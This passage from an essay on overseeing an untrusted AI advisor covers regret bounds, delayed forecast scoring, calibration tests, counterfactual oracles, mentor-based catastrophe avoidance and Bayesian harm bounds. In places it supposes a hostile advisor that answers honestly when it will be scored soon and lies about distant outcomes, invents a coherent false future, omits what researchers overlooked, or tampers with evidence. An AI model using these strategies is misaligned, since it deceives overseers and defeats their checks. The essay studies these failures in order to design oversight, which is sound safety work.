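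Suppose an advisor recommends one change a day to a power company's procedures. Each change saves a little money but removes some spare capacity or a check whose purpose nobody remembers. The managers see the savings and approve. With ρ = 1, an unnoticed loss of 0.1 per decision adds up to 1,000 over 10,000 decisions. Retraining doesn't reduce this loss because the feedback never includes it.

An untrusted advisor may be able to do harm without ever giving a bad answer. *Unexploitable search*, an essay from the UK AI Security Institute, considers tasks with many acceptable solutions, such as advising researchers on which experiments to run first. A hostile advisor could give sound advice every time while consistently leaving out whatever the researchers had overlooked. It could also choose whichever of several equally good programs would make a future attack easier. Feedback on individual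 answers would not reveal either strategy, because each answer is acceptable when judged separately.

The essay proposes a game that makes such choices less predictable. One AI, Bob, secretly chooses a test that labels some answers as evil. Another, Alice, then answers the question. She wins if her answer passes the test. If it fails, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer that passes and scores about as well. With unlimited computing power, Alice's best strategy is to choose at random among all the high-scoring answers. If every bad answer has a good one close to it with a similar score, then at least half of her answers are good.

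A commenter objected that this could push an AI that would otherwise always behave well into giving bad answers half the time. One reply was that the aim is to stop the AI from coordinating its choices across questions, and that limiting bad answers to half may be enough for that. A plan that needs 20 particular bad answers in a row would then succeed less than once in a million attempts. But if each bad answer does a little damage by itself, as at the power company, the AI can still do half the damage it would do by always answering badly.

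## Forecasts that resolve late

Retraining works only if someone can tell good answers from bad ones soon after the advisor gives them. People can check forecasts better than most advice, but they have to wait until the forecast resolves, which is when its outcome is known. Suppose an investment fund considers 1,000 small companies a year and asks an advisor how likely each one is to still be trading in five years. Anyone can look up the answer five years later, but by then the fund has made 5,000 decisions on unscored advice. If each bad decision costs $1,000, a hostile advisor could have cost the fund up to $5 million before the first forecast resolves.

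Even this check depends on how carefully people word the question. The forecasting website Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in a tournament for AI systems in early 2026, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*.

### Scoring a probability

If the advisor gives a company a 70% chance of surviving and it closes, the forecast may still have been a good one. Pomatto (2021) points out that falsifying a probability requires a statistical test, not just casual observation. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (p − Y)², where p is the forecast, Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the company survives and 0.49 if it closes. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

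Suppose the advisor believes that the chance is 70%. If it reports p, its expected score is

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)²

The 0.21 comes from the uncertainty about the company, and the second term is a penalty for misreporting. An honest report of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while 50% gets 0.25 and 100% gets 0.30. A scoring rule is proper if reporting what you believe gives the best expected score, as it does here. The plain distance between p and Y is not proper. Its expected value is 0.7 − 0.4p, which keeps falling as p rises, so an advisor that believes 70% would do best to say 100%.

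A proper scoring rule gives the advisor a reason to be honest only if the advisor wants a good score, which is an agent assumption. The fund can use scores without that assumption by recording its own forecast next to the advisor's and scoring both against the outcome, whichever one it acted on. It can then use the method of weighting experts, with its own judgement as one of the two experts, although the results arrive five years late.

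### What the delay costs

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, describe a simple way to handle late results, which Weinberger and Ordentlich published in 2002. If a result can first affect a decision k decisions later, the overseer runs k separate copies of the learning method and uses them in turn. With k = 5,000, the first copy handles decisions 1, 5,001, 10,001 and so on. Each copy has its last result before its next turn, so it never experiences any delay. If the regret of one copy over n decisions is at most f(n), the total regret over T decisions is at most

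k × f(T/k)

For the best methods f grows like √n, so the total grows like √(kT).

No method can guarantee less regret than 5,000 copies that learn nothing from each other. An opponent can keep the same expert better for a block of 5,000 decisions and then choose again. The overseer gets no results from a block until it is over, so they face T/k decisions, each k times as large, and the formula gives the regret for that problem.

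The low-stakes bound has a factor of k, while this one has √k. The fund makes 50,000 decisions over 50 years. With two experts and no delay, the bound is about 132 more mistakes than the better expert makes. A five-year delay, or 5,000 decisions, multiplies that by √5,000, to about 9,300. Multiplying by 5,000 instead, as in the low-stakes bound, gives about 658,000, far more than the number of decisions.

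Even the better rate is of little practical use here. To get the average excess down to one mistake per hundred decisions, the fund needs about 3,500 decisions, or three and a half years, if results are immediate. With the delay, it needs 17 million decisions, or 17,000 years.

Delay adds much less regret if outcomes come from a fixed probability distribution. Joulani and colleagues show that it then adds a term roughly proportional to the number of unresolved forecasts, instead of multiplying the regret. The overseer incurs this extra regret once and can then rely on what they have learned. But this assumes the advisor is as good in year ten as it was in year one, which is false for an advisor that is waiting for the right moment to lie.

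Joulani and colleagues also extend the method to delays that vary, by starting a new copy whenever every existing copy is waiting for results. Their theorem assumes that a delay's length does not depend on what the overseer chooses. Advice to postpone an audit would break this assumption.

### Checks before resolution

Some errors show up at once because forecasts have to be consistent with each other. Suppose two bidders are competing for a contract that only one can win, and an advisor gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. Someone who trusts these numbers should be willing to pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if the first bidder wins, and $0.50 for the same kind of ticket on the second. Together the tickets cost $1.10 and pay at most $1, so this person loses at least $0.10 whatever the outcome.

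Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a measure. They treat the forecaster's probabilities as prices in a market that adjusts as people trade, and compute the largest profit a trader could guarantee. If the forecaster gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

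This is zero when p and q add to 1. For 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues count as a failed check. For 0.89 and 0.01 it is about 0.057, although both totals are off by 0.1. Errors near certainty count for more because going from 1% to 11% is a much bigger change of opinion than going from 50% to 60%.

The study used ten checks. One tests whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded. Another, for conditional forecasts, tests whether the chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both. A simple check tests whether the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed that check in 58% of pairs built from questions on forecasting websites.

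Paleka and colleagues then compared consistency with Brier scores on questions that had already resolved. On the website questions, violations of the conditional check had a correlation of 0.92 with worse Brier scores. The check on opposites was a much weaker guide to accuracy. Its correlation was 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions written from news articles, where the forecasters that failed it more often tended to be more accurate. The study tested only a few forecasters, and some of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Still, a measure that is available immediately would be valuable for questions that won't resolve for years, and the team has published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028.

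Making a forecaster consistent is easier than making it accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that replaced its first answers with the nearest consistent ones. This made it more consistent on the checks they had corrected for, but didn't reliably improve its consistency on other checks or its accuracy.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) improved both the accuracy and the logical consistency of forecasts. For each question, they generated related questions, collected forecasts and written reasoning from GPT-5.1 for all of them, and trained a smaller model to reconcile the answers. The Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138, a 9.3% improvement, and consistency violations fell by 82–90%. When they asked a language model without this training to reconcile the forecasts, it removed every violation but made the Brier score 4% worse.

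When Yuan and colleagues left out the written reasoning, the improvement in accuracy shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. So most of the gain came from reading GPT-5.1's arguments. A hostile forecaster could write arguments for the wrong number.

A consistent forecaster can be wrong about everything, because the checks only compare its answers with each other. Answering 50% to every question passes several of them. An advisor that wants to mislead can do better by inventing a false but coherent future and deriving every probability from it. Starting a fresh copy for each question does not prevent this, because a question about a company's survival reveals its subject, and every copy can answer from the same false future. Fresh copies do protect the self-correcting methods for multiplication, which hide the real question behind random numbers.

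Consistency becomes more useful when one of the linked forecasts resolves early. Suppose the advisor gives each of the fund's 1,000 companies a 98% chance of surviving for five years. These forecasts imply that about 20 companies will close within five years, so no more than about 20 should close in the first. If 60 close that year, the fund has strong evidence against the advisor four years early, unless a common shock such as a recession explains the closures. First-year results can't expose forecasts that are too pessimistic, however. If the advisor gives sound companies a 50% chance of surviving, a first year with hardly any closures doesn't contradict the forecasts, since the companies could still close later.

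### Tests that an ignorant expert can pass

Even over a long record, calibration, the classic test of a forecaster, cannot show an overseer whether an advisor knows what it is talking about. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 40% of the days with a 40% forecast of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. *Calibeating* describes Foster and Vohra's 1998 result that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be sure of becoming calibrated, whatever the weather does.

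One way to do it is to keep a record of the errors for each permitted forecast, say 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. Suppose the days with a 40% forecast have had 6 more rainy days than they should have, and the days with a 50% forecast have had 3 too few. There is always a neighbouring pair like this, or a forecast with no error, because 0% can never be too high and 100% can never be too low. The forecaster now picks between the two at random, choosing 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. Rain would make the 40% record worse and the 50% record better, and a dry day would do the reverse. Since 1/3 × 6 = 2/3 × 3, the two effects cancel on average, apart from a small error due to the gap between 40% and 50%. Large errors therefore can't build up under any sequence of weather, as long as each day's weather doesn't depend on that day's random choice.

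Calibrated forecasts may be useless. If it rains every second day, someone who always forecasts a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, while someone who has noticed the pattern scores 0, the best possible score.

More demanding tests have the same weakness. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) describes a 2003 theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that use only the forecasts and the outcomes. If an expert who knows the true probabilities is likely to pass such a test, an expert who knows nothing can also forecast in a way that is likely to pass, whatever happens.

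The proof treats the test as a game. An opponent picks the probabilities that govern the weather, the ignorant expert picks a way of forecasting, and the expert wins by passing. If the opponent had to reveal the probabilities first, the expert could copy them and pass, say, 95% of the time, because the test passes anyone who reports the true probabilities that often. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that a player who may randomise loses nothing by committing first in a game like this. So the expert has a randomised way of forecasting that passes about 95% of the time for every possible sequence of weather.

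Sandroni's theorem covers tests that end by a fixed date. Olszewski and Sandroni extended it in 2008 to a broad class of tests with no fixed end date, and Shmaya proved it the same year for essentially every such test that anyone could write down. An overseer can escape these results by demanding more than day-to-day forecasts. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) constructs a test that requires the expert to hand over a complete theory at the start, including what it would predict after events that never occur. An ignorant expert cannot be sure of passing this test. But results of this type set no limit on how long it may take to expose a fraud.

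Another remedy is to restrict the process that the expert is forecasting. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) assumes that the data will eventually reveal fixed features of the process that determine future frequencies. The test requires the expert to name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about those frequencies. An expert who knows the process passes, but an ignorant one cannot be sure of passing.

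An ignorant expert can fail because they don't know which date to name. Suppose the survival rate in a new industry will settle at either 60% or 90%, and the early years give no hint which. An expert who knows the process knows that the data will reveal the rate by year 8, so they name year 8 and state the right rate then. An ignorant expert could also name year 8, but if the data don't reveal the rate until year 12, they would have to guess. Whatever date they choose, even at random, some permitted process takes longer.

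This restores a sound test by assuming something about the environment, and Al-Najjar and colleagues say that no such test is possible without some restriction. Restricting the process is not always enough. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* considers processes in which the order of the outcomes carries no information, like draws from an urn with an unknown mix of balls. It constructs a test that works with unlimited data, but no sound test is possible with finite data. Nobody knows whether wars or financial crises follow a process that can be identified in time to be useful.

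All these tests check whether the expert knows the probabilities. An advisor with bad aims may know them well, pass honestly and start lying afterwards. Paying for accuracy does not solve this. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payment depends on the outcome, and examines whether informed forecasters will accept terms that uninformed ones reject. Such a contract can work for a consultant who wants the money, but an AI system may not care about it.

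The same paper mentions an approach by Echenique and Shmaya (2007) that is closer to the fund's problem. Their approach protects the decision maker from harmful advice without determining whether the forecaster is informed. The fund compares the advisor's scores with its own for the same purpose. An ignorant advisor can pass as an expert in a calibration test, but over enough resolved forecasts it can't harm the fund much more than the regret bound allows.

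### Forecasts that change the outcome

Scoring also assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. Suppose a company's lenders and suppliers read the advisor's forecasts about it. If the advisor publishes a 5% chance of closure, they carry on as usual and the chance is 5%. If it publishes 99%, they withdraw and the chance rises to 99%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.0475 for the first and 0.0099 for the second. An advisor optimizing only for its score would therefore publish the 99% forecast, and the company would almost certainly close.

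Researchers call a forecast that influences its own outcome performative. Mattsson and colleagues count this among the basic problems with using an AI as an oracle, a system that only answers questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) adds that when people ask an oracle about future risks, they want a warning that leads them to prevent what it predicts. An ordinary scoring rule would lower the oracle's score whenever such a warning worked, because the predicted event would not happen.

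Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose the counterfactual oracle, which answers as if it expected nobody ever to read the answer. In outline, it works like this:

1. The oracle writes its forecast.
2. A random device decides, say with probability 1%, to hide the forecast from everybody.
3. If the forecast is hidden, people act without it, and the oracle later gets a score based on what happened.
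4. If people see the forecast, they can use it, but the oracle gets no score.

The oracle is scored only when its forecast had no effect, so it gains nothing by causing a panic. For the company above, its best answer is 5%. The forecast describes what would happen if nobody read it, so it may be wrong about what actually happens, but a warning is meant to change the outcome.

The design makes the shortage of results much worse. With 1,000 questions a year and a 1% chance of hiding each answer, the fund can score only about ten forecasts a year, and it still waits five years for each result. The fund also gets no advice whenever the device hides an answer, including when it most needs a warning.

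The random device is part of the environment, and the overseer can check it. But the argument for safety also assumes that the oracle's only goal is a good score on the current question. An oracle whose goal was to make the company fail would write 99% and accept a bad score in one case out of a hundred. An oracle that aimed for good scores on later questions might do the same, if today's panic made those questions easier to predict. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which the answer is hidden only inside the model that the system uses for planning. Users then always get an answer, but the protection depends entirely on how the system works inside.

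### How well AI systems forecast

By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for the people and the AI systems having answered different questions.

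Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters outscored the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within what chance could produce. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A 20-point gap means the AI team typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, and a 0.26-point gap means about 0.3% lower. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

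In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Guo (2026) had four frontier models forecast all 104 matches, and none beat the prediction market's Brier score. All four had the same favourite in 92% of matches, so an overseer who consults a second AI system may usually get the same answer.

Performance on other kinds of question is less certain. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts he spoke to thought AI systems were still behind the top superforecasters on these questions. He also notes that the best forecasters, human and AI, keep underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems,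 such as the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year.

Hardly any of this evidence concerns distant events. All 297 scored questions in Metaculus's spring tournament resolved between January and May 2026, and a system can enter ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after it submits its forecasts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also said, earlier in the year, that the resolved questions leaned towards short-range topics with plenty of data, while the longer-range ones were still open. Good Judgment has an interest in this criticism because it sells human forecasts, but the dates support its claim.

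Encouragingly, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that several leading models were more accurate than the market long before an event and fell behind only as it approached, when the market reacted faster to news. But these events, too, had to resolve in time for the study. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as an open question whether good calibration extends to vaguer questions about the distant future.

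Testing on past events does not give today's systems a long-term record. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that such tests can only use events after the model's training data ends, and that this period is getting shorter as developers release models faster. It also warns that success over short periods may not predict success over long ones. Testing five-year forecasts on past events would require a model whose knowledge stopped five years ago, which nobody would now ask for advice. By the time today's systems have a five-year record, newer ones will have replaced them, and applying the old record to a new system is an agent assumption.

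A further problem with an untrusted advisor is that it can usually tell from the question when the forecast will resolve. It can answer honestly when it will be scored next month and lie when the outcome is five years away. Testing it on thousands of short-range questions would show the fund how well it can forecast, but not whether it will answer honestly about a company's chances in 2031.

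## Decisions that cannot be undone

Weighting experts and retraining an advisor both work by letting some mistakes happen and recovering the losses later. That is no use when a single mistake is final. A surgeon cannot make up for a fatal error by operating well afterwards. If each decision carries a 1% risk of such an error, the chance of making 1,000 decisions without one is

0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004

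or about 0.004%. A 95% chance of getting through all 1,000 requires a risk of about one in 20,000 per decision.

A learning method can have low average regret and still cause an irreversible catastrophe. Suppose it brings the average risk per decision down to 1/√T, where T is the number of decisions. The average goes to zero as T grows, which is the usual theoretical standard for success. But over 10,000 decisions the risk still averages 1% per decision, so a catastrophe is practically certain. For the total risk to go to zero, the average risk per decision has to fall faster than 1/T. If it falls like 1/T^1.5, the total risk is about 1% over 10,000 decisions and 0.1% over a million.

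Trial and error alone cannot reliably prevent mistakes that cannot be undone. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example that amounts to choosing between two buttons. In one world, button A earns a point every round, and pressing B even once means earning nothing ever again. In another world, the effects are swapped. Someone who doesn't know which world they are in can find out only by pressing a button, so every strategy does badly in at least one of the two. Kosoy calls a state like the one after the wrong press a trap. Many standard learning algorithms keep trying actions at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

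### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, add a mentor, someone who can show what they would do in the current case. A learner (a program that makes a series of decisions) sees an input x and either picks an action y or asks the mentor and does the same as they would. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that the action avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. The chance of surviving all T rounds is the product

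μ(x₁, y₁) × μ(x₂, y₂) × … × μ(x_T, y_T)

Regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's. If the overseer is the mentor, regret is the same as harm, which is how much more likely a catastrophe becomes than if the overseer had made every decision. The goal is for regret to go to zero as T grows, while the learner asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds. The learner never observes μ, because people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

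To learn anything from the mentor's past answers, the learner needs some link between cases. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two inputs, and L is a constant. The assumption is that doing in case x what the mentor did in a similar case x′ is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in x. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a follow-up by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), gives the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption could fail if distance were based on size alone, and the learner would need a measure that treats the two spots as very different.

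### Ask constantly or fail

Local generalization is not enough to avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if a learner asks its mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds, there are tasks on which the mentor is certain to survive and the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This is true even if the learner knows L and all the inputs in advance.

The proof divides the inputs from 0 to 1 into many equal sections, and a coin toss in each section decides which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other action is slightly dangerous in the middle of the section and harmless at its edges, so local generalization holds, but learning which action is safe in one section doesn't help predict which is safe in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million decisions and L = 1. The wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. A learner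 that asks 1,000 times leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and guesses wrong in about half of them. It therefore makes about 450,000 wrong decisions and has about a 0.001% chance of surviving them all.

### When the mentor is predictable

The learner can do much better if the mentor follows a rule from a class simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which rules in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. The class of rules "shut down above some temperature" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule shuts down at 300 degrees and keeps running at 400. The coin-toss construction has one free choice per section, so its VC dimension grows without limit as the number of sections grows.

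Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove their positive theorem for classes of finite VC dimension, provided that the inputs do not concentrate too heavily in any small region. (For a stricter measure of simplicity, the Littlestone dimension, the inputs can be arbitrary.) The learner must know the class of rules. It then works roughly like this:

1. Give each candidate rule a weight, draw one at random in proportion to the weights, and see what action it proposes.
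2. Take that action if the mentor has chosen it in a sufficiently similar case. Otherwise ask the mentor.
3. Now and then ask anyway, and reduce the weight of every rule that disagrees with the mentor.

The weights limit the number of mistakes, as they do for experts, and the similarity test limits the cost of each one.

In an invented example, the mentor shuts down a plant when a gauge shows more than 0.6. The learner knows there is a threshold but not where it is. So far, the mentor has said "run" at 0.50 and "shut down" at 0.70. L is 0.1, and "similar" means within 0.05.

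| Reading | Threshold drawn | Proposed action | Nearest case where the mentor chose it | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.48 | 0.55 | run | 0.50 | Runs, correctly |
| 0.58 | 0.55 | shut down | 0.70 | Asks, and the mentor says "run" |
| 0.62 | 0.65 | run | 0.58 | Runs, wrongly |

The mistake in the last row adds at most 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.4% to the risk. Hundreds of such mistakes would still be disastrous, so a learner with more decisions to make needs a stricter standard of similarity. For a million decisions, the theorem uses a distance of 0.0001.

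Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is then at most T^(−1/3) and the number of questions at most T^(5/6). For a million decisions, these limits are 1% more risk than the mentor and 100,000 questions. The omitted factors matter, since the logarithm alone is about 14. Extra dimensions matter even more: if ten numbers describe each case instead of one, the same formulas give 52% more risk and about 720,000 questions.

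### Actions that change what comes next

In that model, regret compares the learner's actions with the mentor's on the same series of inputs. Like the bound for weighting experts, this leaves out the harm from choices that lead to worse situations. A learner that has pressed the fatal button would have zero regret from then on, because no action is better than any other.

The 2025 follow-up uses nearly the same algorithm in a setting where actions affect later states and nobody can reset the world. It compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the total probability of ending up on a worse path than the mentor is at most R, the learner loses at most about R × T in reward, because a mistake can affect at most all T rounds. A learner that avoids catastrophe in this broad sense therefore also earns nearly as much as the mentor.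 The result requires local generalization to hold for the effects of actions on later states too.

In one dimension, the loss grows like T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds, so over a million rounds it reaches about 3% of the possible reward. With ten dimensions, it reaches about 53%. Plaut and colleagues describe the general rate as barely better than linear when there are many dimensions. They also assume that the learner can measure distances between cases perfectly and so always recognises an unfamiliar situation, which no current method can do.

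### If the proposals are hostile

These theorems are about a known algorithm that asks whenever its rule requires it to. An AI system with its own aims could treat every case as familiar. An overseer who wants the protection therefore has to run the similarity test in separate, trusted software and use the AI only to propose actions.

Part of the guarantee then holds even against a hostile advisor. The overseer acts on a proposal only if the mentor chose the same action in a similar case, so each proposal adds at most L times the permitted distance to the risk. But nothing now limits the number of mistakes. At the plant, a distance of 0.05 allows an extra risk of 0.5% per decision, which could leave less than a 1% chance of surviving 1,000 decisions. A distance of 0.0001 limits the total extra risk to 1%, but covering every reading from 0 to 1 would take about 5,000 past cases, more than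 the number of decisions, so the overseer would ask the mentor nearly every time. A hostile advisor can force this at any distance by always proposing an action the mentor never takes.

The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has a 1% risk of catastrophe per decision, a learner that copies them perfectly has no regret but only a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000 decisions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications without one. Their approach requires trusting the mentor instead of the advisor, and the mentor must also behave consistently enough for local generalization to hold.

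### Kosoy's sane mentor

Kosoy asks less of the mentor's skill but is equally strict about safety. (She calls this person an "advisor", but they play the mentor's part.) The mentor is ε-sane if two conditions hold in every state:

- They never take an action that destroys long-term value, such as one that leads into a trap.
- They take an action that is best in the long run with probability greater than ε.

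The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the mentor behaves. Each round, it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and finds the best action under it. If, under every remaining hypothesis, the mentor would sometimes take that action, the learner takes it. Otherwise it lets the mentor act for that round. It then updates the probabilities and drops any hypothesis that has become too improbable.

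With the two buttons, the learner needs to delegate only once. A sane mentor never presses the fatal button, so when the learner sees the mentor press A, it can rule out the world where A is fatal.

Unlike Plaut's learner, Kosoy's can eventually perform much better than its mentor. A mentor who takes the best action 1% of the time and a mediocre but safe one otherwise is good enough, because the learner can discover on its own which of the safe actions is best. If about 10,000 future rounds matter, the bound on regret is on the order of 10,000^(3/4) = 1,000 rounds' worth of reward, and the bound on the number of delegations is on the order of 10,000^(1/4) = 10. Both bounds also contain factors that grow quickly with the number of hypotheses.

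The first sanity condition is an agent assumption about the mentor, and the whole guarantee depends on it. If the mentor presses the fatal button by mistake, the harm cannot be undone, and a learner that believes the mentor is sane would conclude that the button was safe. An earlier essay, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, weakens the condition by allowing "corrupt" states in which neither the mentor nor the reward is reliable, but the mentor must still avoid leading the learner into them. The essay calls even this "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". It also notes that the method is unsuitable for an AI meant to prevent catastrophes, since the method assumes a mentor who can already avoid all of them.

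### Doing without a mentor

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) replace the mentor with the option to do nothing, which always scores 0. Acting means following an existing policy, which can gain at most 1 point but lose any amount. They assume that the policy is beneficial in one familiar case and that its payoff changes by at most L per unit of distance from there. Their algorithm never acts beyond a certain distance. Within that distance, it divides the cases into small boxes and acts in each box until the results show that acting there does harm.

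For a million rounds, the permitted distance is about 13.8. If L is 2, one attempt loses at most about 28 points, which is small over that many rounds. The method fails if every case is far from the familiar one, because then there is no safe place to start learning. Liaw and Plaut also acknowledge that it covers only losses that enough later rounds could outweigh, so it does not cover a death or a trap.

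The guarantee assumes that the payoff from acting changes gradually with the reading. This is partly an assumption about the advisor, even when the overseer can always fall back on their own information, because the payoff depends on the advisor's policy as well as the world. The assumption rules out a hostile advisor who gives excellent advice at a reading of 0.500 and disastrous advice at 0.501.

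### Listening to the most worried plausible theory

Another approach is to estimate the risk of each proposed action and block the action if the risk is too high. This is difficult because nobody knows the correct theory of how the world works. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence equally well. One of them is right, but nobody knows who, and a majority vote could overrule that person. If the committee instead adopts its members' highest estimate of the risk, it can't underestimate the true risk.

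Real theories differ in plausibility, so Bengio and colleagues use a shortlist. They start with a prior probability for each theory, update it on the evidence, and rank the theories from most to least probable. A theory stays on the shortlist if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let δ be the accepted chance that the method fails. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never leaves the shortlist. The true risk is then never higher than the highest risk estimate given by any theory on the shortlist.

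If the true theory has a prior probability of at least 10% and the overseer accepts a 5% chance of failure, α must be below 0.5%, for example 0.4%.

| Theory | Probability now | Share of running total | Estimated risk of harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% | 100% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 26% | 1% |
| C | 4.9% | 4.9% | 20% |
| D | 0.1% | 0.1% | 90% |

Theory D is excluded, and the bound is 20%. The average risk over all four theories, weighted by their probability, is 1.4%. An overseer who blocks actions with a risk above 5% would block this one if they used the bound but allow it if they used the average.

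The proof relies on misleading evidence being rare. W, which is 1 divided by the true theory's current probability, never rises on average. Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If such a price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, someone could buy the share, sell it if it reached that price, and make money on average. So there is at most a 5% chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below a twentieth of its prior.

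None of this works if the true theory is missing from the list. Its prior probability is zero, and no evidence can raise it through Bayesian updating. Suppose every theory on an engineer's list treats the failures of two cooling pumps as independent, but the pumps share a power supply. Every theory may then put the risk of a double failure at one in a million, and even the highest estimate would be wrong. A longer list helps, but it gives each theory a smaller prior. If the true theory has a prior of one in a million, α must be below 0.00000005, and the overseer has to consider some very implausible dangers.

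For an AI agent, a theory in this framework describes both how the agent picks its actions and how the world responds. Suppose an untrusted advisor knows which 1% of suppliers sell contaminated stock. Under a theory about suppliers alone, any supplier it recommends carries a 1% risk, but if the advisor recommends only the contaminated ones, the true risk is 100%. The bound covers this case only if the list of theories includes one in which the advisor behaves that way.

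An advisor could also tamper with the evidence. As long as the records are accurate, the theories "harm occurred" and "the records show harm" predict the same data, so the evidence doesn't distinguish them. After successful tampering, the evidence would favour the wrong theory. Until then, both are likely to stay on the shortlist, so the method can block the first attempt if the overseer counts tampering itself as harm.

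Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a payout is too large. With a very small α, the method blocked almost every action, which prevented explosions but also lost most of the rewards. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything and the machine often exploded. In between, it did about as well as averaging the theories. When the limit was set too high, even knowing the exact risks did not prevent explosions. If every action has a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 actions is 93%.

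### Making decisions reversible

Sometimes the overseer can make a decision easier to undo, which lowers the stakes and can turn a problem that needs a mentor into one that the low-stakes bound covers. Economists have long studied the value of keeping a choice open. For example, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied irreversible land development in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*.

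Suppose developing a valley now would earn $10 million this decade and $50 million in the next. Leaving it alone would earn nothing this decade, and in the next the untouched valley would have a 40% chance of being worth $100 million and would otherwise be worth nothing. Its expected value of $40 million is less than the $50 million from development, so someone who ignores the possibility of learning more would develop at once and expect to earn $60 million.

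Now suppose that people will know the valley's value by the end of this decade. If they wait, they can preserve it when it is valuable and develop it when it isn't:

0.4 × $100 million + 0.6 × $50 million = $70 million

Waiting costs $10 million in lost earnings, but the information gained is worth $20 million, since waiting brings $70 million with it and only $50 million without it. Economists call this $20 million the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If people could restore a developed valley for free, they could develop now, learn, and then choose, for a total of $80 million. That is $10 million more than they would get by waiting, so they should be willing to pay up to $10 million for the ability to restore the valley.

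Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's argument concerns information that arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. If people can learn only by developing, waiting brings just $50 million, and a small trial may be the best choice. Suppose developing a tenth of the valley reveals the value of the rest, and all the amounts are proportional to area. The trial earns $1 million this decade, then $95 million in the next if the valley is valuable and $50 million if it isn't. The expected total is $69 million, nearly as much as waiting brings when information arrives on its own. Staged policy trials use the same idea.

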